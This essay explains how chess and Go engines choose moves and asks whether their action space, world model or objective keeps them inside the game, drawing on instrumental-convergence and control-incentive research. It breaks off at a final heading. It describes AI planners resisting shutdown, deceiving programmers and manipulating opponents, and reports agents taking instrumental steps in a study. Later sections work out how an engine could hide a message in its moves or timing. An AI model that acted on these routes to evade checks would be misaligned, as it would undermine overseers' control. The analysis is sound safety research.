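# What confines chess and Go engines to the game: their actions, their world model or their objective

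## How a chess or Go engine chooses a move

A chess or Go engine is a computer program that takes a position and returns a move. The best engines have long been stronger than any human player. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. Engines also come up in debates about AI risk because they do on a small scale what many writers fear from more general systems: they look ahead, compare the futures that different moves lead to, and pick the move that leads to the best one. Yet no engine of this kind has tried to win by distracting its opponent or stopping its operator from switching it off. To explain why, we need to know how an engine chooses a move.

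### The game tree and minimax

Engines work on a game tree, whose root is the current position. Each legal move is a branch leading to the position it produces. The opponent's replies branch from that position, and so on until the game is over. Each final position has a score, usually +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs (Plaat, 2026), counts 5,478 legal positions in noughts and crosses, few enough for a computer to list them all. But chess has about 10^47, and Go on the full-size board has about 10^170.

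Minimax is the rule that turns scores at the bottom of the tree into a choice at the top. It assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the engine. Plaat's example is a tree with three moves for the engine and three replies to each, where a higher number is better for the engine:

| Engine's move | Scores after the three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
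| Middle | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| Right | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

The engine plays Middle, and the position is worth 2. Left and Right each contain a 6, but after either move the opponent has a reply that leaves only a 1. In a deeper tree, the engine repeats this calculation level by level from the bottom up, taking the lowest value where the opponent moves and the highest where the engine moves.

No computer can do this for the whole of chess. At a billionth of a second per position, Plaat calculates, the job would take about 10^38 seconds. So the engine stops after a certain number of moves and calls an evaluation function, which puts a number on the position it has reached without looking any further. For decades programmers wrote this function by hand as a weighted sum,

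h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + … + cₙfₙ(s),

where s is the position, each f measures some feature of it (the balance of pieces, how freely they can move, how safe the king is) and each c is the weight of that feature. Such a function is blind to a queen that will fall on the next move. The search finds captures of that kind, and the evaluation spares the search from running to the end of the game.

### Alpha-beta search and Stockfish

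Most of the positions that plain minimax examines cannot change its answer. Alpha-beta search gives the same answer but skips branches that cannot affect it. It keeps two running bounds, alpha and beta. Alpha is the score the engine can already guarantee, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold it to. In Plaat's small example, the engine has two moves, with two replies to each. The replies to the first move score 3 and 6, so that move is worth 3. The first reply examined for the second move scores 2, so the opponent can hold that move to 2 or less. Since the first move already guarantees 3, the engine can skip the remaining reply.

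The savings grow with the size of the tree. A tree with ten moves at every turn and a depth of six has a million positions at the bottom. If the search tries the best moves first, it needs to examine only w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1 of them, where w is the width and d the depth. In this example that is 1,999, about twice the square root of the total. This lets an engine look about twice as far ahead for the same work. Real engines come fairly close to this best case because they use ingenious methods to guess which move to try first.

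Stockfish, a free, open-source chess engine, uses alpha-beta search. Its evaluation function was once the set of manually designed features that Plaat describes. In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports. NNUE stands for an "efficiently updatable" neural network, one that needs only partial recalculation after a typical move. The network takes basic inputs such as where the pieces stand and returns a value for the position. It was trained on evaluations of millions of positions, which an engine had produced by searching each position to a moderate depth. In tests at the time, the new version gained more than 80 points of Elo, the usual scale of playing strength. The developers deleted the old handwritten function in August 2023, by which time it was about 250 points weaker, according to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's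 documentation. The engine plays much better with the network, even though it can examine only about half as many positions per second.

When few pieces remain, Stockfish can also use tablebases, which its documentation describes as files with the exact result of every endgame up to seven pieces. If the current position is in the files, the engine first discards every move that would give up a win or a draw, then searches only the rest.

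### Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaZero

Go resisted this approach for a long time. A player has around 200 moves to choose from in a typical position, against about 35 in the middle of a chess game, and nobody managed to write a fast evaluation function that judged Go positions well. Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, gets round both difficulties by sampling. It does not examine every reply. It builds up a tree one position at a time, over thousands of rounds, and each round has four steps:

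1. Select: starting at the root, follow the most promising moves down to the edge of the tree built so far.
2. Expand: add one new position there.
3. Play out: from the new position, play moves at random until the game ends.
4. Back up: carry the result back to the root, updating the count of visits and wins at every position along the way.

"Most promising" has an exact meaning. A common selection rule, UCT, gives each move the score

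wins/visits + C·√(ln N / visits),

where N is the number of visits to the position above it and C is a constant that the programmer sets. The first term favours moves that have done well and the second favours moves that the search has hardly tried. Plaat works through a case with two moves and C = 1. After one round each, move a has a win and move b a loss, so a scores 1.83 and b scores 0.83, and the third round goes to a. That extra visit raises b's score to just over 1.04 although nothing new has happened to b. If the search goes on neglecting b, its score keeps creeping up until the search gives it another try. When time runs out the program plays the move with the most visits, since a high win rate over a handful of visits may be luck.

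AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, replaces the random games with a neural network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network with two outputs. Given a position, it returns a probability for each possible move (the policy) and an estimate of how the game will end (the value). Each simulation in the search moves down the tree by choosing moves that combine a high policy probability, a high average value and few visits so far. When the simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network estimates its value, and the search includes this estimate in the averages of the positions above it. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move.

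The network began with random parameters and learned entirely from games that AlphaZero played against itself, 44 million of them in the case of chess. After every game the program scored the final position by the rules, giving a result z of −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²,

where π stands for the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The first term pulls v towards the actual result, the second pulls p towards the moves the search ended up preferring, and the last keeps the parameters small. A better network makes for a better search, and the better search supplies better targets for the network.

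AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, yet AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games in their match. Its opponent was the 2016 version of Stockfish, which used a handwritten evaluation function, so the result does not carry over to the current program. Silver and colleagues suggest that such a selective search can work partly because averaging over many positions tends to cancel out the evaluation function's errors, whereas minimax passes the largest errors straight up to the root.

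### The common form: A, M and U

Despite these differences one line covers both programs:

a* = argmax over a ∈ A of E( U | a, M )

A planner is any system that chooses an action by predicting what each option leads to and scoring the results. Its options make up its action space, A. For each action a in A, the planner uses a world model M to predict the possible outcomes and an objective U to score them. It then takes the action a* with the highest expected value E, which is the average score weighted by how likely each outcome is.

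| | Stockfish | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| A (action space) | The legal moves in the position; in tablebase endgames, only those that keep the win or draw | The legal moves in the position |
| M (world model) | The rules of chess, and an opponent who always finds the best reply | The rules of the game, and an opponent who moves as AlphaZero's own search would |
| U (objective) | The result of the game, with a network's estimate where the search stops | A result of −1, 0 or +1, with the estimate v where the search stops |

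The three parts are easy to identify in AlphaZero. The network's policy output has 4,672 slots for chess, one for every combination of square and type of movement, and 362 for Go, one for each point on the board and one for passing. Many of these moves are illegal in any given position, so the program sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules as its world model, M. The search uses the rules to work out the position after each move and to tell when a game is over. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, has to learn a substitute for them. AlphaZero's objective, U, is the score z.

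The fit is not exact. Minimax takes no average, because it treats the opponent's best reply as certain. In match play, AlphaZero chooses the move with the most visits, which usually but not always has the highest average. The evaluation network belongs partly to M and partly to U, since it stands in for both the play that the search did not simulate and the score at the end. This is fairly harmless in AlphaZero, because v is a forecast of z, the result of a game. Stockfish's network learned from the evaluations produced by earlier searches, so its connection to actual results is less direct, but it too only rates chess positions.

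### Consequentialism and instrumental convergence

In writing on AI, choosing actions for their predicted consequences is called consequentialism. The term refers to a kind of reasoning, not to the ethical theory that judges acts by their results. *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory website with many pages on AI safety, breaks this reasoning into parts using the example of a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose only goal is more paperclips. Predicting that the machine would improve its own abilities if it could requires four assumptions: it can forecast what follows from improving itself and from not doing so, it forecasts more paperclips if it improves itself and fewer if it doesn't, it ranks outcomes by their paperclips, and it does whatever it predicts will lead to more. The first two assumptions correspond to M, the third to U, and the fourth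 to the choice over A.

By this standard, Arbital classes a chess program that searches far ahead as a consequentialist, but only over a narrow domain, because it chooses moves for their expected results on the board. Humans reason across domains. In Arbital's example, a chess move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, the prize money rents a car, and the car goes to the supermarket for milk. An engine considers only the first step, from the move to winning the game. A system that could learn many domains and follow chains like this one would, in Arbital's terms, start to be a consequentialist about the real world.

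A program can behave as if it aimed at a result without reasoning in this way. One that has learned to play the video game Pong may just repeat what won before, with no model of what happens when it moves the paddle. Arbital calls this pseudoconsequentialism. The full AlphaZero program compares possible futures when it searches. Without the search, its policy output p would probably be pseudoconsequentialist, because it reproduces moves that earlier searches favoured and does not compare futures itself.

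Arbital also claims that as a chess player becomes strongly superhuman, descriptions such as "it tries to control the center" stop applying, and an observer can say only that its next move will help it win. In a comment below the article, a reader asks whether the claim would be refuted if two superhuman engines had recognisable styles, one as aggressive as Mikhail Tal and the other as cautious as Tigran Petrosian, both former world champions. Such styles would not necessarily refute it, because several moves often preserve a win, and an engine can choose among them according to its style without losing the game.

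A system may also know about far more than it plans over. In *Context dependent consequentialism*, the Alignment Forum user mattmacdermott treats how much a system knows and how broadly it reasons about consequences as probably separate dimensions. A single system might choose its chess moves by explicit search but its jokes by repeating ones it had heard, without considering their effect. It might understand very well how to take control of computer chips but never include that in the plans it compares. Arbital describes a general system as one that learns many domains and reasons across them, but a system could have one of these abilities without the other.

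Much of the worry about consequentialist machines rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means serve very different goals. A machine cannot make paperclips or cure diseases once it is switched off, so a planner with either goal would tend to prefer plans in which it stays on, provided that it can affect whether it is switched off and foresee the consequences. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are also useful for almost any goal. Arbital's list of troublesome strategies includes resisting shutdown, building subagents and deceiving the programmers. The article attributes these to some degree of consequentialism combined with some grasp of the relevant domains. Steve Omohundro, who did much to start this line of argument, used a chess-playing robot as his example.

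Actual engines are a puzzle for this view. They search thousands or millions of positions a second for a way to win, and a power cut in the middle of a game would stop them from winning it. Yet Stockfish does nothing to keep itself running, get a faster computer or unsettle its opponent. There are three possible explanations. Engines may stay inside the game because they can choose only legal moves, so A contains no other way to win. They may do so because they model only the board, so M never predicts an effect on anything else. Or they may do so because they are scored only on game results, so U gives no value to an event in the room. All three restrictions hold for both Stockfish and AlphaZero, so we can't tell from watching them play which one keeps them inside the game. The answer matters a good deal for the argument that solving hard problems requires dangerous consequentialism.

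## When a planner acts on things outside the game

A chess engine always has some effect on the room it runs in. Its processor gives off heat, and its victories may spoil an opponent's evening. But the engine does not pick its moves for the sake of the heat or the bad mood. Steering outside the game means choosing an action because of its predicted effect on something that is not part of the game. Let X be an outside variable of this kind, such as how calm the opponent is. A planner can steer X only if three things are true:

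1. The options in A differ in their effect on X.
2. The world model M represents this difference.
3. The difference in X changes the score that the objective U gives.

If a planner's model wrongly predicted that a move would affect something outside the game, the planner could still choose the move for that effect, but the attempt would fail.

A side effect is an effect outside the game that played no part in the choice of move. Heat is an easy case because every move uses about the same electricity, M contains no temperatures, and U does not depend on them. The opponent's mood is less obvious, because some moves upset people more than others. Stockfish still doesn't choose those moves for their effect on mood, because the opponent in its model has no moods.

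### Foreseen effects and intended ones

A planner can foresee an effect without intending it. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for intention. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car is a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

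The same test works for a chess program that can predict its opponent's feelings. Suppose it beats someone who then sulks for an hour. The sulking was a side effect if the program would have chosen the same move knowing that the opponent would sulk whatever it played.

An outside effect can also be one of several reasons for an action. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and who would keep the money if she received only one of these benefits. Their full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that together would make another action just as good. That set includes all three benefits but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives. By the same reasoning, a program that chose a move partly for its chess value and partly to rattle the opponent would be steering.

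### The instrumental control incentive

The three conditions have a formal counterpart in causal influence diagrams, which show a decision problem as points joined by arrows. One point is the decision D, another is the score U (there may be several), and the rest are other features of the situation. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive: an agent has one on X if it can influence its score by way of X. A diagram with a single decision admits such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path

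D → X → U,

where each arrow may stand for a chain of several.

"Admits" is weaker than "has". The diagram shows what affects what, but not by how much. If there is a path through X, some set of numbers that fits the diagram will produce the incentive. If there is no path, no numbers will. Once we have the numbers, the incentive is present if, for every best policy π* (a policy is a rule for making the decision),

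E(U with X as it would be after d | π*) ≠ E(U | π*)

for some alternative decision d. To apply this, we keep the best decision but let X turn out as it would have done after d. If the expected score changes, part of the best decision's score depends on its effect on X.

Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It must get the beans, work the espresso machine and prevent anyone from switching it off before it has finished. Each of these steps lies on a path from the robot's decision to the coffee, so each can become an instrumental goal. Staying switched on lies on the path to many different goals, which is how instrumental convergence appears in a diagram.

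An earlier definition was met whenever the agent would score more if it could set X however it liked. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that this includes events the agent cannot bring about. A chess program would win more often if its opponent had slept badly the night before, but no move can change last night's sleep. There is no arrow from the program's move (D) to the opponent's sleep (X), so there is no instrumental control incentive. The same paper uses a broader term, impact incentive, that also covers predictable side effects.

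The path has only two arrows, while steering has three conditions. The difference comes from whether the diagram shows how the world works or how the agent represents it. Ward and colleagues allow both readings. In their example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. A diagram of the real events has a path from Louis's driving to the death he wanted. A diagram of the events as Louis represents them has no such path, because he thinks the pedestrian is a stranger, so he did not intend to kill his uncle in this way.

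A program that models only the board can be in a similar position. Its move may help it win by upsetting the opponent, but no path in M runs through the opponent's feelings. We use the planner's own diagram, made up of A, M and U, to determine whether it is steering something, and the world's diagram to determine whether the steering would work. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, similarly infer an agent's incentives from the model for which its behaviour is optimal, even where the real environment contains other paths.

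### A constructed example with eight planners

To see what each restriction does, consider a constructed example with made-up numbers. A program is playing chess against a person, and draws are impossible. It has two good moves. Against a reference opponent, a fixed standard of play that nothing in the room can disturb, the quiet move wins with probability 0.60 and the sharp move with probability 0.55. The person plays just as well as the reference opponent while calm. But the sharp move unsettles them half the time, and this raises the program's chance to 0.75. The sharp move therefore really wins with probability

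0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.65.

Some versions of the program have a third option, which is to blast noise from the computer's speaker and then play a mediocre move. The move is worth only 0.50 as chess, but the noise disturbs the person so badly that the program's actual probability of winning is 0.90.

Each part of the planner comes in two versions:

- **Actions.** Narrow actions are the two legal moves. Wide actions add the disturbance.
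- **Model.** A board-only model predicts play against the reference opponent. A broad model also predicts how the person will react.
- **Objective.** A formal objective scores a move by the value of the resulting position against the reference opponent, whatever happens in the room. A physical objective scores the event of a win being recorded. A planner with a board-only model can only predict this event from the board, so it treats the two as equivalent.

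This makes eight planners. The middle columns of the table give the score that each planner expects from its options.

| Actions | Model | Objective | Quiet move | Sharp move | Disturbance | Choice | Real chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Board-only | Formal | 0.60 | 0.55 | – | Quiet | 0.60 |
| Narrow | Board-only | Physical | 0.60 | 0.55 | – | Quiet | 0.60 |
| Narrow | Broad | Formal | 0.60 | 0.55 | – | Quiet | 0.60 |
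| Narrow | Broad | Physical | 0.60 | 0.65 | – | **Sharp** | 0.65 |
| Wide | Board-only | Formal | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Quiet | 0.60 |
| Wide | Board-only | Physical | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Quiet | 0.60 |
| Wide | Broad | Formal | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Quiet | 0.60 |
| Wide | Broad | Physical | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.90 | **Disturbance** | 0.90 |

Only two planners steer, and both combine a broad model with a physical objective. The one limited to legal moves picks the sharp move for its effect on the person, and the one with wide actions makes the noise. In this example, then, either a board-only model or a formal objective is enough on its own to prevent steering. Limiting the planner to legal moves does not prevent steering, but it reduces the gain over the quiet move from 0.30 to 0.05.

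The pattern follows from the diagrams. A board-only model leaves the person's state of mind out of the planner's diagram. A formal objective keeps the arrow from the move to the person but removes the path from the person to the score. Allowing only legal moves removes neither, because the person can see a legal move and react to it. The incentive formula gives the size of the effect. If the program plays the sharp move but the person stays as calm as after the quiet one, the chance of winning drops from 0.65 to 0.55, so unsettling the person contributed 0.10. For the disturbance, the chance drops from 0.90 to 0.50.

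The result for the formal objective depends on the reference opponent. Suppose U instead scored the final position of the actual game, which depends partly on the person's replies. A broad model would predict that an unsettled person plays worse and ends up in lost positions more often, so the planner would choose the sharp move. Scoring only chess positions is therefore not enough to confine the planner to the game if the person can affect which positions come up.

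A path through X also does not guarantee steering. If the sharp move unsettled the person only one time in five, it would win with probability 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.59. Even the planner with a broad model and a physical objective would then play the quiet move, which wins with probability 0.60. That planner would still have an instrumental control incentive if unsettling the person also raised the quiet move's chance to 0.75, because the quiet move combined with the sharp move's effect on the person would win with probability 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.63. Ward and colleagues distinguish more generally between an incentive, which concerns what the best policy would gain or lose from control over X, and an intention, which concerns the reasons for the policy the agent chose.

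The example leaves out training, which could favour the sharp move because of the move's real results, even if M contained only the board. It also leaves out the planner's own computation, a resource that could help it play better chess.

### Testing for steering from the outside

Six of the eight planners play the quiet move, so a spectator could not tell those six apart. An experimenter could find out more by replacing the person with a machine that always plays like the reference opponent, and making sure that the planner's model includes the change. The planner that chose the sharp move to unsettle the person will now switch to the quiet move, which scores 0.60 to the sharp move's 0.55. The six that already played the quiet move will keep playing it.

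Ward and colleagues apply this kind of test to a program trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin right in front of the program, it still went on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. Another program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it.

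The test can go wrong when the change also gives the system other information. In one of Ward and colleagues' trials, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make C-4. GPT-4 more likely refused because the added sentence made the request look more dangerous.

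More recent systems also provide some evidence that usefulness matters even when the available actions stay the same. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested whether language-model agents would take the kinds of steps that instrumental convergence predicts. They did so in 84 of 1,680 runs. In one comparison, the agents were allowed to take such a step in both versions of a task, but it helped with the task in only one. The rate was 7.6 percentage points lower in the version where the step did not help, as we would expect if the agents chose the steps partly for their results. But this test is looser than the chess example, because a language model does not have a separate A, M and U that an experimenter can switch one at a time.

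### Predicting an effect without using it

Researchers have proposed training AI systems in a way similar to the planner with a broad model and a formal objective, which can predict that a move will upset the person but ignores this when it chooses. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, a post about an idea of Chris Olah's, describes an agent that maximizes its reward but ignores any effect that runs through the program that computes the reward. The agent would then have no incentive to rewrite that program.

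Farquhar and colleagues develop this into a path-specific objective, which scores an action as if some sensitive part of the world, such as a person's beliefs, had developed without the action's influence. In one of their tests, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. An agent with the path-specific objective scores each action as if the person stayed where they were, so it gains nothing from the push and takes the long path for a reward of 1.

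If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the same agent takes the short path. It responds to where the person is but does not try to move them. The formal objective in the chess example is stricter, because it still scores moves against the reference opponent when the person is already upset. The planner therefore would not take advantage of the person's distress either.

Neither kind of objective prevents side effects. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in the topics they see. With the path-specific objective, users' preferences changed more slowly and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. But the preferences still drifted, and drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive to influence people keeps them safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to harm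 them, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) raise the related objection that an agent with no control incentive on X can still learn to behave as if it were manipulating X when X and the score are statistically linked.

An objective can also remove incentives by leaving out later events. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that rewards each step separately and adds an overseer's approval of that step to the reward. Its analysis uses the same path criterion. At each step, the agent has a control incentive on that step's state and rewards but not on those of later steps, while an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive on all of them.

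### Bostrom's control methods and Xu and Hubinger's types of agent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies ways to keep a very capable AI system under control. According to John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), Bostrom separates methods that limit what the system can do from methods that shape what it aims at. Boxing puts the system where it cannot cause harm, for example by restricting its outputs. Stunting reduces its abilities or the information it receives. Domesticity gives it modest aims, so that it has little reason to interfere with most of the world.

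Boxing, stunting and domesticity correspond only roughly to restrictions on a planner's actions (A), world model (M) and objective (U). Boxing limits how outputs physically reach the world, so a boxed system that can only answer yes or no might still choose its answer for its effect on the reader. Stunting makes a system less capable in general, whereas Stockfish plays superb chess with a model that contains no people. A domestic system still has aims in the world, even if they are small, while a planner with a formal objective has none.

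*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) sorts agents mainly by whether their objectives score states of the environment, observations, internal states or actions. A physical objective in chess scores the environment, or observations if the goal is to see the result on a screen. A formal objective is best classed as scoring internal states and actions together, since a move's value depends only on the move and the position in the program's memory. Xu and Hubinger also note that behaviour rarely reveals an agent's type. An agent that scores its observations but does not know it can fool its sensors will act just like one that scores the environment. Similarly, the planners in the table with physical and formal objectives behave the same way when their world model covers only the board.

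A planner with a board-only model or a formal objective compares the consequences of its actions, but the consequences that affect its choice are positions in a game whose rules are completely known. In this respect, the example goes against the conclusion of Xu and Hubinger, who hold that all agents that reason about the consequences of their actions are dangerous, because we do not know the causal structure of reality.

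Xu and Hubinger quote the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who lists preferences that someone might have about a chess move. They might like the look of castling, want to keep a bishop, want to win the game, want people to respect their research team, or want a fulfilling life. Xu and Hubinger treat these as a single scale of consequentialist agents that look further and further ahead. But the division between formal and physical objectives falls in the middle of that scale, at "I want to win", which is formal if it refers to the value of a position in the abstract game and physical if it refers to a result that someone writes down.

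## Actions confined to legal moves

A chess engine answers with a few characters, such as "e2e4", which means that the piece on e2 goes to e4. An engine can be restricted in its action space, the options that its search compares, or in its output channel, the physical route by which the running program affects anything. Stockfish has a narrow action space, but on most computers its output channel is wide, so its short answers don't show that it has no way to act outside the game.

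### How Stockfish sends a move

Stockfish does not draw a chessboard. It works behind a separate program, the interface, which shows the board to the user and exchanges text with the engine. The usual format for this text is UCI, short for universal chess interface. In the words of *Description of the universal chess interface (UCI)* (2006), an engine on Windows is "a normal exe file". A move comes about in four steps:

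1. The interface sends the position, often as the starting position plus the moves played so far.
2. It sends the command "go", usually with the time left on each player's clock.
3. While the engine searches, it can report its progress, such as the depth reached and the best line found so far.
4. The engine prints "bestmove" and a move, which the interface plays on the board.

None of this physically limits the engine to chess. The Chess Programming Wiki describes engines as programs that the interface usually starts and then exchanges messages with. python-chess' *UCI engine communication* shows how a few lines of code can start Stockfish on the user's computer, or an engine on a remote one. Like any ordinary program, an engine can normally read and write its user's files and open network connections. A malicious program could follow UCI fully and return decent moves while deleting the user's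 files between them.

UCI carries more than moves. An engine can send "info string" followed by any text, and the interface will display it. The interface can also send the engine its opponent's name, title and rating, and whether the opponent is human; the specification's example is a grandmaster called Gary Kasparov. So a UCI engine could, in principle, display a message aimed at a particular opponent.

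Stockfish never chooses a message for its effect on the reader, because its search doesn't compare messages. The search lists the legal moves, scores them and passes the best one to code that prints it. Other code prints progress reports in a fixed format, whatever their effect on the reader. If we moved Stockfish to a computer with no network connection and no files to damage, its search would choose moves in the same way, so the output channel isn't what confines it to the game.

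The user can shorten the list of options further. The UCI command "searchmoves" followed by e2e4 and d2d4 limits the search to those two opening moves. If a user named only two losing moves, the engine would return one of them, even if another move would win.

Some programs also check each move after the engine chooses it. In an example on pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for the Go programming language, Stockfish plays against itself at ten milliseconds per move. A separate program tracks the board, and everything halts if it rejects a move. It should never reject a move from Stockfish, which chooses from a list of legal moves, but the check matters much more for a system that can write anything.

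### Adding options to the search

Adding actions outside the game to Stockfish's list of legal moves would not make its search favour them. Suppose a programmer added a second version of every move, so that the search could choose between "play e2e4" and "play e2e4 and display the words 'You are lost'". Both options lead to the same position in the engine's model, so they would get the same score. A search normally keeps the first of two equal moves, so whether the message appeared would depend on the order of the list. The message might well upset the opponent, but that effect would play no part in the choice.

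That is less reassuring when the message is harmful. "Play e2e4 and delete the opponent's files" also gets the same score as "play e2e4". If every move came in ten versions, nine of them destructive, and the program broke ties at random, it would do damage nine times out of ten without choosing any action for its effects outside the game. In the eight-planner example, the planners with wide actions and a board-only model left the speaker alone only because the noise came with a mediocre chess move. If the noise had come with the quiet move, the two options would have tied at 0.60.

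An engine whose action space excludes destructive actions cannot take them, either deliberately or by accident. A board-only model or a formal objective can remove the planner's reason to do damage, but it gives the planner no reason to avoid doing damage by accident.

### The argument from a small action space

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is odd to describe a chess program as trying to win. The program does not bait weaker opponents into mistakes, look for more games to win, or insist that it has won when the opponent makes an illegal move. The post attributes this to training, which never rewarded such behaviour. The post argues partly against *The Problem*, an introduction to the dangers of advanced AI from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

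A MIRI employee who worked on *The Problem* argued in the comments that chess systems are safe because "they have a very small action space", not because they lack goals. With so few possible outputs, we can generate them all in advance and check whether any is liable to kill everyone. The employee thinks this could plausibly work with several orders of magnitude more outputs than chess has, but not for general systems, because nobody can check by hand everything they might output in every setting where people might use them. The employee also rejected the post's suggestion that people at MIRI expect even a chess bot to become dangerous with enough optimization, and had never heard anyone there say so.

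The numbers support the reply for chess. A UCI move names a starting square and a destination, plus a letter if a pawn is promoted. On an empty board, a rook has 896 possible moves across all 64 starting squares, a bishop has 560 and a knight has 336. These cover every pair of squares that any piece can move between. Promotions add another 176, for a total of 1,968 possible outputs. At ten seconds each, one person could look through them in under six hours. A thousand times as many would take about 680 eight-hour days, which a small team could manage.

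A great advantage of this kind of check is that we don't need to know how the planner works. If every option is harmless, the one it picks will be harmless too, whatever its world model and objective. We can read Stockfish's list of options from its code, but it is much harder to find out what a large neural network models or what its objective is.

But a move counts as "harmless" here if it couldn't kill everyone, and such a move can still unsettle a person. One planner in the eight-planner example steered this way, using only legal moves. The MIRI employee's argument explains why a chess program can do little damage, but it does not fully explain why actual engines never use even the small influence that legal moves allow.

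The reply equates a small action space with a lack of generality, but a system that answers "yes" or "no" to any question has only two outputs and could be extremely general. We couldn't tell whether it was safe by checking the two words in advance, because "yes" may be a harmless answer to one question and a fatal answer to another. Chess moves are easier to check for safety because their effects outside the game hardly depend on the position. But if a businessman had promised to sell his company whenever Black castled, someone checking the moves would need to know about the promise.

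The post's author used the narrowness of the training as the criterion, rather than the number of outputs. The author argued that a language model could learn to play chess well, but that training for good moves would not give it a "desire to win" that showed in its actions or in how it described itself. This claim is about the aims that training produces, while the MIRI employee's argument is about what a system could do whatever its aims were. Both could be right, but a system with broad aims and very few outputs would satisfy the employee's condition and not the author's.

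### How much information legal moves can carry

The check on 1,968 outputs covers each move separately. Even if no single move can do any harm, a long enough sequence of moves could encode a message, and we can calculate how long that message could be.

Information is measured in bits, where one bit is a choice between two options. A choice among n options can carry at most log₂ n bits. The Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) gives about 35⁸⁰ possible sequences of moves in chess and 250¹⁵⁰ in Go. In other words, there are about 35 options at each of 80 turns in chess and 250 at each of 150 turns in Go. Each player makes half the moves, so the most that one player's moves can carry is:

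- chess: 40 × log₂ 35 ≈ 40 × 5.1 ≈ 205 bits
- Go: 75 × log₂ 250 ≈ 75 × 8.0 ≈ 600 bits

With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, each character takes about 4.75 bits, so a player could send about 43 characters in a game of chess and 125 in a game of Go. There are 35⁴⁰, or about 6 × 10⁶¹, possible chess messages, so nobody could check every sequence of moves in advance, though they might check each individual move.

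A player who used the full capacity would lose. The message would dictate every move, and most legal moves in most positions are bad. A program that will not give up any chance of winning can send information only when several moves are equally good. If kₜ moves tie for best at turn t, its capacity over the game is

Σ log₂ kₜ.

Suppose that in a 40-move game one move is clearly best on 10 turns, two moves tie for best on 20 turns, and four tie on the other 10. The total is 0 + 20 + 20 = 40 bits, a fifth of the maximum and enough for eight characters. The program could increase its capacity by also playing slightly worse moves. If it accepted moves that lowered its chance of winning by one percentage point, and this doubled its options on every turn, it would gain 40 bits. But it would play one of the worse moves about half the time, which would lower its chance of winning by roughly 20 percentage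 points over the game.

Someone also has to decode the message, which requires knowing the code and working out which moves the program rated as equal, most easily by running a copy of the program. An ordinary spectator would not notice the message, because the moves would still be good chess.

A UCI engine could also convey information through the time it takes over each move, because it controls when it prints its answer, within the interface's limits. If an observer could tell eight different delays apart, each move would carry three extra bits, or 120 over the game. That is more than half of what the moves themselves could carry, and restricting the engine to legal moves does not prevent it. An interface could prevent it by holding back every answer until a fixed time had passed.

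Capacity also measures only how many different messages a player can send, not how much effect those messages have. The choice between the quiet move and the sharp move carries one bit, which was enough to unsettle the person in the eight-planner example.

### A Go program that suspects there is a world beyond the board

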